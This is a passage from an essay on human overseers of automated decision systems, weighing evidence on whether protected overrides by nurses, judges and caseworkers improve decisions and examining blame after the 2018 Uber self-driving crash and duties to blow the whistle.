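Legislators have a reason to treat reports and overrides differently. A report leaves the decision with the employer, so a mistaken one wastes some time and causes some embarrassment, and the law can protect anyone who had reasonable grounds for making it. A mistaken override changes what happens to a patient or claimant before anyone else has looked at the case, so the employer has a real interest in being able to respond.

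The difference is much less convincing when the employer has told someone to override, because an overseer who overrides the software is doing what her job requires, while a whistleblower steps outside her ordinary role. Reports are also too slow for many of the decisions overseers face. The discharge nurse's complaint might improve the software by spring, but that is too late for the man recovering from bowel surgery, who is leaving this morning.

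A nurse who overrides the software can reduce her risk by also filing a safety complaint. The override form can serve as that complaint if it has a box for safety concerns and a copy goes to the hospital's patient safety office. A hospital that punished her soon afterwards would have to explain why the complaint had nothing to do with it. This won't protect her if she only thought the software was wrong about one patient and had no wider concern about it.

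### A new treaty and union contracts

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted its first treaty on platform work in 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify it as a global minimum standard for people who work through apps. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and, like the Platform Work Directive, covers only platform work, so it does not protect a nurse on a hospital ward.

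A union contract may help her sooner. American union contracts commonly allow discipline only for just cause and let an outside arbitrator decide disputed cases. An arbitrator can hear from clinical experts on both sides, which avoids the problem that led to the veto of AB 2575. The arbitrator also doesn't have to find that the override was the *sole* reason for a dismissal. But a lower rating may not count as discipline, so an employer could keep an adherence target unless the contract specifically addresses it.

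Some nursing contracts also have a procedure for a nurse to record her objection to an unsafe assignment on a form before carrying it out. This protects her objection but leaves the decision with her manager. A clause on overrides would have to name the decisions a nurse can make without her manager's consent and prohibit the hospital from counting them against her. In Europe, Article 28 of the Platform Work Directive lets countries use collective agreements to set more specific data protection rules for automated management. Most American nurses have no union contract, however, so they depend on whatever their employer chooses to promise.

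## Does protecting overrides make decisions worse?

A rule that protects nurses who override software protects them even when they are wrong, which is why the hospitals that opposed AB 2575 feared it. Suppose that when the discharge nurse and the software disagree, the software is right four times out of five. A rating that deters her from ten overrides then prevents eight mistakes, but also two correct overrides. The hospital could admit that the rating is unfair to her and still argue that patients are better off with it.

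If this objection is right, people who can freely overrule a good system will usually make its decisions worse. Economists have tested this prediction with hiring managers and judges, who already had that freedom.

### Hiring, bail and sentencing

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that gave an online test to applicants for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. They judged hires mainly by how long they stayed in the job, because turnover was the companies' main problem and the median worker left after 99 days.

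Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired people whose job tenures were 6 to 7% shorter. Green-rated applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the red-rated applicants hired before them. The managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter tenures in return for faster workers, since more exceptions brought no detectable gain in output per hour.

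Hoffman and colleagues could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. But the result held when they looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, where this explanation is less likely.

Judges setting bail did even worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. A strict judge will see less misconduct by defendants because she releases fewer of them, so the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate.

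"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

These figures depend on an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, Angelova and colleagues could use lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened to people whom stricter judges detained. Without that estimate, the data are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The method is reasonable and the result held under several variations, but the 90% figure is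 less certain than it sounds.

The bail study is strong evidence for the objection because judges have about as much authority and protection as an overseer can have, and most of them still overrode badly.

It is harder to tell whether overrides make sentencing better or worse. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk assessment to recommend some nonviolent offenders for alternatives to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Overall incarceration didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who reoffend more often. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual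 relative increase was 4 points.

This leniency should not be counted as error. Courts have long given young people milder sentences because they consider them less to blame, and a score that predicts reoffending does not measure blame. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. The judges' overrides will therefore seem harmful to someone whose priority is reducing incarceration, but perhaps not to someone more concerned with sparing teenagers. Some of the discretion is harder to defend, because in the courts where the score had most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

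### Doctors and AI

Recent trials in medicine compare clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, and AI alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

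The researchers designed their system to show where the physician and the AI disagreed and to criticize both sides. That seems to have helped, because in an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians using ordinary GPT-4 did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. In another trial, on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer and didn't outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several of these experiments. GPT-4 is several generations old, so physicians would probably add less to today's models on cases like these.

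One experiment recorded enough detail to judge how good the overrides were, which average scores don't show. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper imply that the AI's answers were right 87.5% of the time, so physicians who copied every answer would have done better.

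In 92 cases, a physician disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, and one of the two was right. The AI was right in 61 of these cases and the physician in 31, so the overrides lost about twice as many correct answers as they saved. In 17 other cases, the same physicians gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* that physicians' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, while the accuracy of the study's AI agent stayed about the same. This is evidence against the idea that people are most useful in rare cases, where software has seen few examples.

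In both the dermatology questions and the written cases, the physician and the software worked from the same text, which favors the AI. Staff on a ward also see the patient. The discharge nurse doubts the software because she watched a man stop for breath on the way to the bathroom, and a written case would either leave that out or give it to the software too.

### Staff who know something the software doesn't

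Child-protection staff usually have information that their software lacks, and their record is much better. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial with 4,681 children. Teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of going into foster care. The score was based on past records, while the teams also had the new allegation. They were free to ignore the score.

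Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, though the teams investigated no more families overall. The reduction didn't come from investigating more of the high-scoring children either. The teams' notes suggest the score let them focus on what had changed in the family since its earlier contact with the agency.

The law didn't allow Grimon and Mills to test whether the algorithm would have done better alone, so they estimated its performance using assumptions that favored it. Teams with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This doesn't show that people improved on the algorithm, but the teams compared far better with it than the bail judges did. When teams with the tool declined to investigate children with the top score of 20, those children later suffered only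 slightly more harm than average. Children with the same score whom teams declined to investigate without the tool had fared much worse.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, also found benefits in a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and reports of later maltreatment fell. The supervisors kept their discretion, so a risk score can improve decisions even when nobody is required to follow it.

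In Allegheny County, where hotline staff overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels, the overrides also made decisions more equal. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with 9% when workers made the decisions. The workers looked at the whole report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. In a summary for GroupLens, a University of Minnesota research lab, the researchers describe a worker who thought a prison term ten years ago was irrelevant to a family's present situation.

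A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because a real difference in danger would justify a difference in investigations. Cheng and colleagues also found that the algorithm was better than the workers at predicting new reports and foster placements, the outcomes it was trained to predict. But a new report depends on who is watching a family as well as on what happens to the child. The workers said they were trying to judge present risk and safety, so their disagreement with the algorithm's scores was partly about what to measure.

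### What makes an override likely to help

Whether overrides improve accuracy depends on the system as well as the person. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer overrides, and *f* the share of correct ones that she overrides. If there are only two options, such as discharging a patient or keeping him, overriding an error corrects it and overriding a correct recommendation spoils it. Her overrides then raise accuracy only if

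*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

A hypothetical nurse overrides 40% of incorrect recommendations and 5% of correct ones. The table shows her effect on 1,000 recommendations from three systems.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors she corrects | Correct recommendations she spoils | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 120 | 35 | 85 more correct |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | 5 fewer correct |
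| 2% | 8 | 49 | 41 fewer correct |

Her skill is the same in every row, so when a hospital buys better software, she can go from being a useful overseer to a harmful one without doing anything differently.

But accuracy counts all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose again that going home too soon is nine times as bad for a patient as an unnecessary night on the ward, and that all the system's errors are premature discharges. In the bottom row, the nurse's eight corrections are then worth 72 unnecessary nights, and she causes only 49. Patients are better off with her overrides even though most of them are wrong. This is true only when the override is the cautious choice. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert is taking the more dangerous option, so she should be much surer that she is right.

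Better information raises *h* only if the overseer can tell which information matters. The hiring managers could interview applicants, but their exceptions still turned out badly. Angelova and colleagues asked the bail judges which facts they considered beyond those in the algorithm. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar years of experience, so the better judges had not learned which facts to ignore through longer careers.

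People learn little from experience when they don't find out how their decisions turned out. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. The little feedback that judges get can also mislead them. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

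An overseer also has to tell the system's errors from her own. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment in Douglas County, Colorado. When a score differed from the team's view, caseworkers tended to explain it away by saying that the algorithm relied on old data or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. The caseworkers' criticisms may well have been true, but a team that makes them every time it disagrees with a score can't discover when it is wrong.

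Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had a similar difficulty with citations. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if the cited sources didn't seem to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. Workers in Allegheny were in a better position because they could check a score against the original records, and they overrode it more often when it was wrong.

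### Does protection produce the bad overrides?

None of these researchers compared protected overseers with unprotected ones. They measured how well people override, but the objection is also that protection leads to more overrides and that the additional ones are bad.

Protection adds doubtful overrides. In the earlier example, protection and time relief together lowered the nurse's override threshold from 92% to 50%, so she began to override when she was only 60 or 70% sure that the software was wrong. If her confidence is well calibrated, the software is wrong in about 70% of the cases where she is 70% sure, so most of the added overrides are right and protection improves decisions. Protection makes decisions worse if she is overconfident and the software is wrong in only 20% of those cases. Most of the bail judges presumably believed their overrides were right, so overconfidence is a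 serious possibility.

However, fear of reprisal doesn't correct overconfidence. It suppresses the overrides the nurse is least sure about, and an overconfident nurse may be sure of the wrong ones. Pressure on judges is also a poor substitute for skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often before elections, but misconduct barely changed.

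A small experiment suggests that the way an organization assigns responsibility affects diagnostic accuracy more than the amount it assigns. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 physicians in China different statements about how they and the AI's developers shared responsibility. Physicians who bore all of it diagnosed 60% of cases correctly, compared with 59% in a control group. Those who shared it equally with the developers got 50% right, though that drop could be due to chance. Physicians under a "dynamic" arrangement did best, at 72%, which Liu and Wu attribute to the arrangement reminding them of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. With 24 physicians in each group and no real patients, these results are only suggestive. They give some support to the worry that people take less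 care when they can share the blame, but they don't support the idea that giving clinicians all the responsibility makes them more accurate.

### Protecting a person without protecting every decision

A hospital can reverse a nurse's override without penalizing her for it. On the surgical ward, pressing the button only delays a discharge until a doctor has seen the patient. If the nurse is right one time in five, the hospital pays for five examinations and prevents one unsafe discharge, which is probably worth the expense. It could let the doctor send the other four patients home without lowering the nurse's performance rating.

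Review is the best reply to the objection, but it has limits. It takes time, and in an emergency the first decision may be the only one that counts. A nurse who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert at night may, in practice, have made the final decision. Review also helps only if the doctor examines the patient. A doctor who glances at the same screen and agrees with the software will reverse the nurse's good overrides along with the bad ones.

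Another reply is to protect only overrides made in good faith. At a minimum, the overseer should honestly believe the system is wrong and have taken a reasonable look at the case, given the time she had. This standard excludes a nurse who dismisses an alert without going to the bedside, and a benefits officer who corrects scores only for people of his own nationality. It should protect a careful nurse who turns out to be wrong. It can't be much stricter, because a nurse who expects her manager to scrutinize her reasons afterwards will behave much as if she had no protection.

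A good-faith test addresses fairness, though, and does little to make overrides more accurate. Most of the weak bail judges would pass it, since a judge can sincerely believe that an out-of-state address makes a defendant dangerous. An employer therefore needs a way to deal with people who are honest but often wrong.

An employer can train staff who override poorly, show them how their past decisions turned out, or move them to other work. These steps need not be reprisals if the employer judges all of a person's decisions by the same standard, including the bad recommendations she accepted. A hospital that reviews only overrides is in effect setting a target for how often staff follow the system. The employer also needs many cases before it draws conclusions. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, of which around 110 were overrides. Three bad overrides in a year are very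 weak evidence about a nurse's skill.

The employer could also protect overseers who accept a recommendation in good faith as fully as those who reject one, as AB 2575 would have done. That would answer the complaint that protection encourages people to override. But it would also make deferring to the software more attractive, which is far more harmful when the software is poor than when it is excellent.

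### Would a better-protected overseer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who wants agencies to test human oversight before they rely on it, makes the more basic objection that people mostly can't correct systems as oversight policies expect. He argues that these policies then give flawed systems unearned legitimacy, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a human has the final say. If he is right, protecting the overseer could do harm by making a weak safeguard look strong.

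Poland's job centers fit his argument well. Counselors with full protection from reprisal would probably have changed more profiles, but the ministry would still have been rationing help with a formula that had no defensible standard for assigning people to groups. Those people needed someone to replace the formula or give them a right of appeal.

Successful overrides can create the same difficulty. An official in Allegheny County could cite the 9% racial gap as evidence that the tool is fair, even though workers kept the gap that small by overriding the tool. If the county later lost those workers or automated their decisions, the gap could widen to the 20% that Cheng and colleagues estimated. Evaluators of a system with a human overseer should therefore consider how it would perform without one.

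Green's argument is a good reason not to adopt a system merely because a protected human will watch it. But it gives little reason to leave existing overseers unprotected, since their fear does not improve the system. Frightened overseers also leave less evidence of its faults. If forty nurses override the same kind of recommendation and write down why, the hospital has a reason to investigate the software. If they all keep quiet, the log will look the same as if they had agreed with the recommendations.

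### When the system is much more accurate than the person

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA that, for five basic cognitive tasks, AI alone may soon provide better care than either physicians alone or physicians who control an AI. They expect AI to do some clinical work autonomously by 2030, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service.

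For tasks like these, it is a mistake to give the overseer a general duty to override the software whenever it errs, because she usually can't tell which recommendations are wrong. The harder she tries to correct them, the more harm she may do. A deployer that holds her to this duty is asking her either to make decisions worse or to pretend to check them.

She can still have a narrower duty to act when she knows a specific fact that the software lacks and that could plausibly change its answer, or when the software has plainly failed, for example by using another patient's blood test. A system that is right 99% of the time on accurate records can't be trusted when it has the wrong patient's record. But if she merely reads the same blood tests differently, she should usually defer or ask a doctor.

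Often the best first step is to give the software the missing fact. The discharge nurse could record that the man stopped twice for breath and ask for a new recommendation. If it changes, she doesn't need to override anything. If it stays the same and the software can use what she typed, breathlessness alone may not be a good enough reason to keep him. If the software can't use it, her observation is still a reason to hold him until a doctor has seen him.

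A nurse with this narrower duty still needs protection, perhaps more than before. When everyone knows a system is nearly always right, a manager will tend to assume that anyone who overrides it is wrong. The hospital also gives up little by protecting her, because a nurse who acts only on specific facts will seldom override the system.

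## Who should answer for the harm when an overseer lacked standing?

Suppose the discharge nurse lets the software's recommendation stand, and the man dies at home two days later of a blood clot in his lung. The hospital's log shows her name beside the decision but not the consent rule or her rating, so anyone who reads only the log will blame her.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. People then continue to think that the technology is sound and that the human was at fault.

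Rules can place the blame on a human operator without anyone choosing a scapegoat. Aircraft certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. If the autopilot hands over on time and the plane still crashes, under these rules only the pilot can have failed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot, who had spent most of his flying hours monitoring automated planes, raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

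Operators can end up in this position for reasons other than a lack of standing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators switched off emergency cooling pumps because their instruments wrongly indicated too much water. Elish writes that they lacked sufficient information or authority, but their main problem was information, since they had the power to override the safety system and used it.

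Sometimes the manufacturer takes the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The public heard about this nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the days after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has worked out the causes.

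The concept describes blame that falls on the wrong person, so we can't use it to decide whether a particular operator deserved blame. That depends on what she could have done and what stopped her.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

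The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it ignored her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. Then it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash.

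Vasquez looked down toward the bottom of the center console for about five seconds, looked up about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had spent about a third of the trip looking there, once for 26 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

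Vasquez's personal phone was streaming a television talent show at the time. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction just before the crash. In *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argue that the phone the police said she was looking at was not the one streaming the show. If so, the police were wrong to say she was watching television, though she was still looking away from the road.

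The NTSB also found serious faults in how Uber ran the tests. The company had no safety department. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash.

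The agency named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a system closely because it rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times. Her conduct appears ninth in the agency's list of findings, but the list isn't a ranking, since its second finding is that the emergency services responded well. Kratter and Morrison treat it as one when they write that her conduct "barely cracked" the agency's top ten concerns.

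Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further explanation, the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, which avoided a possible court precedent on who is liable (Fortune, 2018). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported.

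### What the Uber case supports

The case fits Elish's account of where blame tends to go. Uber's managers decided how many people sat in the car, whether anyone checked on them and whether the car could brake hard by itself, yet only the person behind the wheel faced charges. Soon after the crash, before investigators had examined the software, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver.

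It is less clear that the blame was undeserved. Vasquez could take control by touching the wheel or the brake, and Uber had trained her to do it quickly. None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions fear of reprisal. A month before the crash, Uber had reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that company leaders demanded that operators "crush miles", but also that operators could take breaks as needed to stay alert. Uber did fire nine operators in the year before the crash, but for using their phones.

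Vasquez therefore had more standing than the discharge nurse. Protection from reprisal would not have kept her eyes on the road, so the crash is a poor example of what happens when overseers are afraid to intervene. But it shows that a deployer can share responsibility for a death without threatening anyone, because Uber gave one person a monotonous task at which people predictably fail and then hardly checked how she was doing.

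One change Uber made after the crash does concern standing, because it lets any employee in the division ask for a suspension of testing through "concern reporting". This might have helped an operator who thought the whole program was unsafe, but Vasquez already had the means to stop her own car.

### The discharge nurse in three versions

The nurse's position is easier to judge if we vary one thing at a time. In each version below, she suspects that the man is unwell, but the discharge goes ahead and he dies. The table shows who is to blame for his death.

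| | Nurse | Supervisor | Hospital | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has no power to override | None, if she asked for consent | Most, if she refused without a good reason | Most, if nobody was there to ask | Some, if it left out a usable override |
| She has the power but would probably lose her job | Some | Some, if she backed the threat | Most | Little |
| She has the power and would face a mild penalty | Nearly as much as with no penalty | Little | Some | Little |

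In the first version, the nurse asked her supervisor for consent and the supervisor refused. The nurse had no duty to stop the discharge herself, because she couldn't, though she would be at fault if she hadn't asked, or had described the man's breathing too vaguely for anyone to judge it. The supervisor then had both the information and the authority. If she examined the patient and misjudged his condition, she may have made an honest mistake, but she has no such excuse if she refused because the ward needed the bed. If no supervisor was on duty, the hospital is at fault for a rule that left nobody able to stop the discharge.

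In the second version, the hospital lets nurses override on their own judgment but has fired the last two who did. The nurse still ought to press the button if the man's life seems to be in danger, but by the argument from fair opportunity, the threat reduces her blame if she doesn't. How much blame remains depends on what she knew. If she thought there was one chance in fifty that he was seriously ill, she is hardly to blame. If his lips were blue, she still bears a good deal of blame, even though she would have lost her job. The managers who made the threat are most to blame, because they gave her a strong reason to fail at the task they had assigned her. A supervisor who repeated the threat shares their blame, unless she was equally afraid for her own job.

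In the third version, the nurse's penalty is the $200 loss from the earlier example, which does little to excuse her. The hospital is still at fault for penalizing an override it had asked her to make.

The developer's share of responsibility varies less because the developer doesn't write the consent rule or rate the nurses. It has to answer for the software, including whether it told the hospital that the software doesn't account for breathlessness. It would also share responsibility for the threat if it sold the hospital a tool for ranking nurses by how often they override the software, knowing that managers would use the rankings to discipline them.

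Blaming one of these people does not reduce the blame the others deserve. If a lifeguard is looking at her phone while a swimmer drowns, and the pool's owner has locked away the rescue equipment, neither is less to blame because of the other. Compensation is different because a court has to divide a fixed sum.

An overseer can use fear of reprisal as an excuse only if that fear actually stopped them from intervening, so Vasquez could not have used it even if Uber had threatened operators who took over too often.

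### What an unprotected overseer still owes

A nurse who can't fairly be expected to risk her job may still have to do something less risky. She can object, which usually takes a minute. If her supervisor overrules her, she can write in the patient's record that the patient stopped twice for breath, so that the next doctor or nurse knows. That note may be used against her later, since it proves that she noticed the problem, so a hospital that wants honest records has another reason to protect its nurses.

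She can also tell the patient that breathlessness after surgery can be serious, that he may ask to see a doctor before he leaves, and that he should come back at once if it gets worse. This is often the most useful thing she can do, because he can act on it without the hospital's consent. Other overseers have fewer options. A benefits officer can explain how to appeal, but people in Poland's profile III had no right of appeal. A safety driver has no time to warn a pedestrian.

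Reporting the problem to the patient safety office may help later patients, especially when the fault keeps recurring. If the hospital punishes objections and reports as severely as overrides, the nurse is also excused for not objecting or reporting.

She should not sign a statement that she has reviewed a patient when she hasn't. Other people rely on her signature, and a false one hides the fact that nobody checked.

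Declining the role is harder to require. The nurse could lose her income, and patients gain nothing if a more frightened colleague replaces her. The case for declining is strongest when her presence misleads people, for example when the hospital assures a regulator that a nurse can stop any unsafe discharge and she knows she can't. Even then, it may be enough for her to tell the hospital in writing that she can't do what it has promised. If the hospital keeps making the promise, she has to consider whether to tell the regulator.

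### Is there a duty to blow the whistle?

The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard answer to when employees may or must go public in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when the car was hit from behind. He thought employees may go public if their company threatens serious harm to the public and they have told their immediate superior, then exhausted the channels inside the company. They are *obliged* to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will bring about the necessary change and is worth the risk to themselves.

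The discharge nurse would rarely meet these last two conditions. Her evidence is her memory of a man pausing in a corridor, and one such story is unlikely to change how the hospital uses its software. But on De George's view, a nurse with records of forty similar cases may be obliged to go public once the hospital has ignored her, provided the likely benefit is worth what she stands to lose.

The philosopher Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this theory doesn't fit actual whistleblowers, who usually suffer a great deal and seldom prevent the harm. In some well-known cases, the harm had already happened. He proposed that the duty comes from complicity. On his account, people must reveal what they know if they justifiably and correctly believe that their organization is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work for it will contribute to the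 wrong if they stay silent.

After the Uber crash, a technical program manager phoned the detective on the case. According to Wired, the manager worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame, and said that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to get cars on the road. Herzberg was already dead, so the call could not prevent the harm, and De George's conditions don't explain well why anyone would have a duty to make it. Davis's theory explains such a duty better if the manager's own work had contributed to the program.

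Davis's theory also explains why an overseer may owe more than a bystander. If the hospital reassures patients by pointing to its nurses, a nurse who can't stop a discharge is helping to mislead them, while a colleague in the laundry is not. But the theory can be very demanding for someone already under threat. Davis could reply that people often have to accept larger losses to avoid taking part in a wrong than to prevent one by others. That seems right for a nurse who signs false reviews every day, but too strict for one who told her supervisor the truth and kept her job.

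Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola's *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019) instead treats whistleblowing as a practice that belongs inside a well-run organization, where officeholders owe one another an account of how they use their powers. On this view, reporting that the discharge software has no effective overseer is part of the nurse's job, and the hospital has to provide a safe way to do it. This suits overseers better than a picture of the whistleblower as a lone hero. But it gives less guidance to a nurse whose hospital has no safe channel, who most needs to know how much she must risk.

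Some people report problems when they have less to lose. Five days before the crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller emailed executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained drivers and frequent damage to cars. He urged the company to put a second operator back in each car. Gizmodo reports that Miller sent the email just before leaving for another job. We don't know whether the timing was deliberate, but a company that hears such warnings mainly from departing employees should ask why those who are staying don't raise them.

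### Does excusing overseers leave nobody responsible?

A critic may worry that accepting these excuses would leave nobody to answer for the man's death. The nurse was afraid, the supervisor followed policy, the developer delivered what the hospital ordered, and the manager who designed the rating scheme had never heard of the patient.

However, the nurse's excuse is that the hospital threatened her when it owed her the standing she needed. So the evidence that makes her less to blame is also evidence against the hospital. An earthquake that kept her from the ward would excuse her too, and then there might be nobody to blame, but people chose the rating scheme.

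The hospital could argue that its threat made no difference because she would have trusted the software anyway. If that is true, the threat didn't cause this death, and the hospital has less to answer for in this case. It still took an unjustified risk with every patient on the ward, just as a landlord who removes the smoke alarms is at fault before there is a fire. It is often impossible to establish whether a missing safeguard would have worked. Nobody knows whether a second operator would have seen Herzberg in time. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photos on their phones told Wired that they would not have done it with another person in the car. This suggests that a second operator would have helped, though the two had an interest in saying so.

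"The hospital" is also too vague an answer if no person inside it has to account for the decision. Responsibility should fall on those who had the authority to change the rating or the consent rule and who knew, or should have known, how it affected overseers. Written warnings help to identify them. Executives who had read Miller's email could no longer say that nobody had raised the danger of using one operator. The five days between the email and the crash left little time to hire and train more staff, but the executives could have paused the tests, as Uber did the day after the crash.

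A court can hold an organization liable without identifying a guilty manager, which helps when many people each contributed a little to a bad arrangement. The vetoed AB 2575 would have supported this approach by barring a hospital from arguing that a worker's failure to override ended the hospital's liability. If a hospital has to pay for harm that occurs because its overseers are too afraid to act, it has a financial reason to stop intimidating them.

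## What must an organization supply, and how can anyone check that it has?

The ten requirements below are specific enough for an inspector to find that a hospital has failed them. A hospital that only tells the discharge nurse it "supports her clinical judgment" has made a promise that nobody can check, because it is consistent with any rating scheme or staffing level. The hospital can say this without changing anything on her ward.

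Some requirements apply whenever an employer makes someone responsible for overriding an automated system, even if that person is a customer service agent who checks suggested replies. Others depend on how much harm a bad output could do and how quickly.

| | Requirement | The hospital fails if | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A written list of what she may override or halt | Nurses on one ward disagree about what they may stop | Always |
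| Authority | Effect without prior consent | Holding a patient back has to wait for a signature | Depends on the stakes |
| Authority | A fallback for when the system is off | Nobody knows who would review discharges by hand | Depends on the stakes |
| Authority | A rule on who may restart the system | The manager who needs the beds decides alone | Depends on the stakes |
| Time | Overrides count as work | Twenty minutes spent on an override count as lost time | Always |
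| Time | No adherence target | Agreeing with the software affects a rating or bonus | Always |
| Time | Slack in output targets | She can meet her target only if she overrides nothing | Always, but the amount varies |
| Protection | No reprisal, including through ratings and contract renewal | An agency nurse loses her next contract over a careful override | Always |
| Protection | Review by someone outside her line of management | Her own manager rules on whether a penalty was a reprisal | Depends on the stakes |
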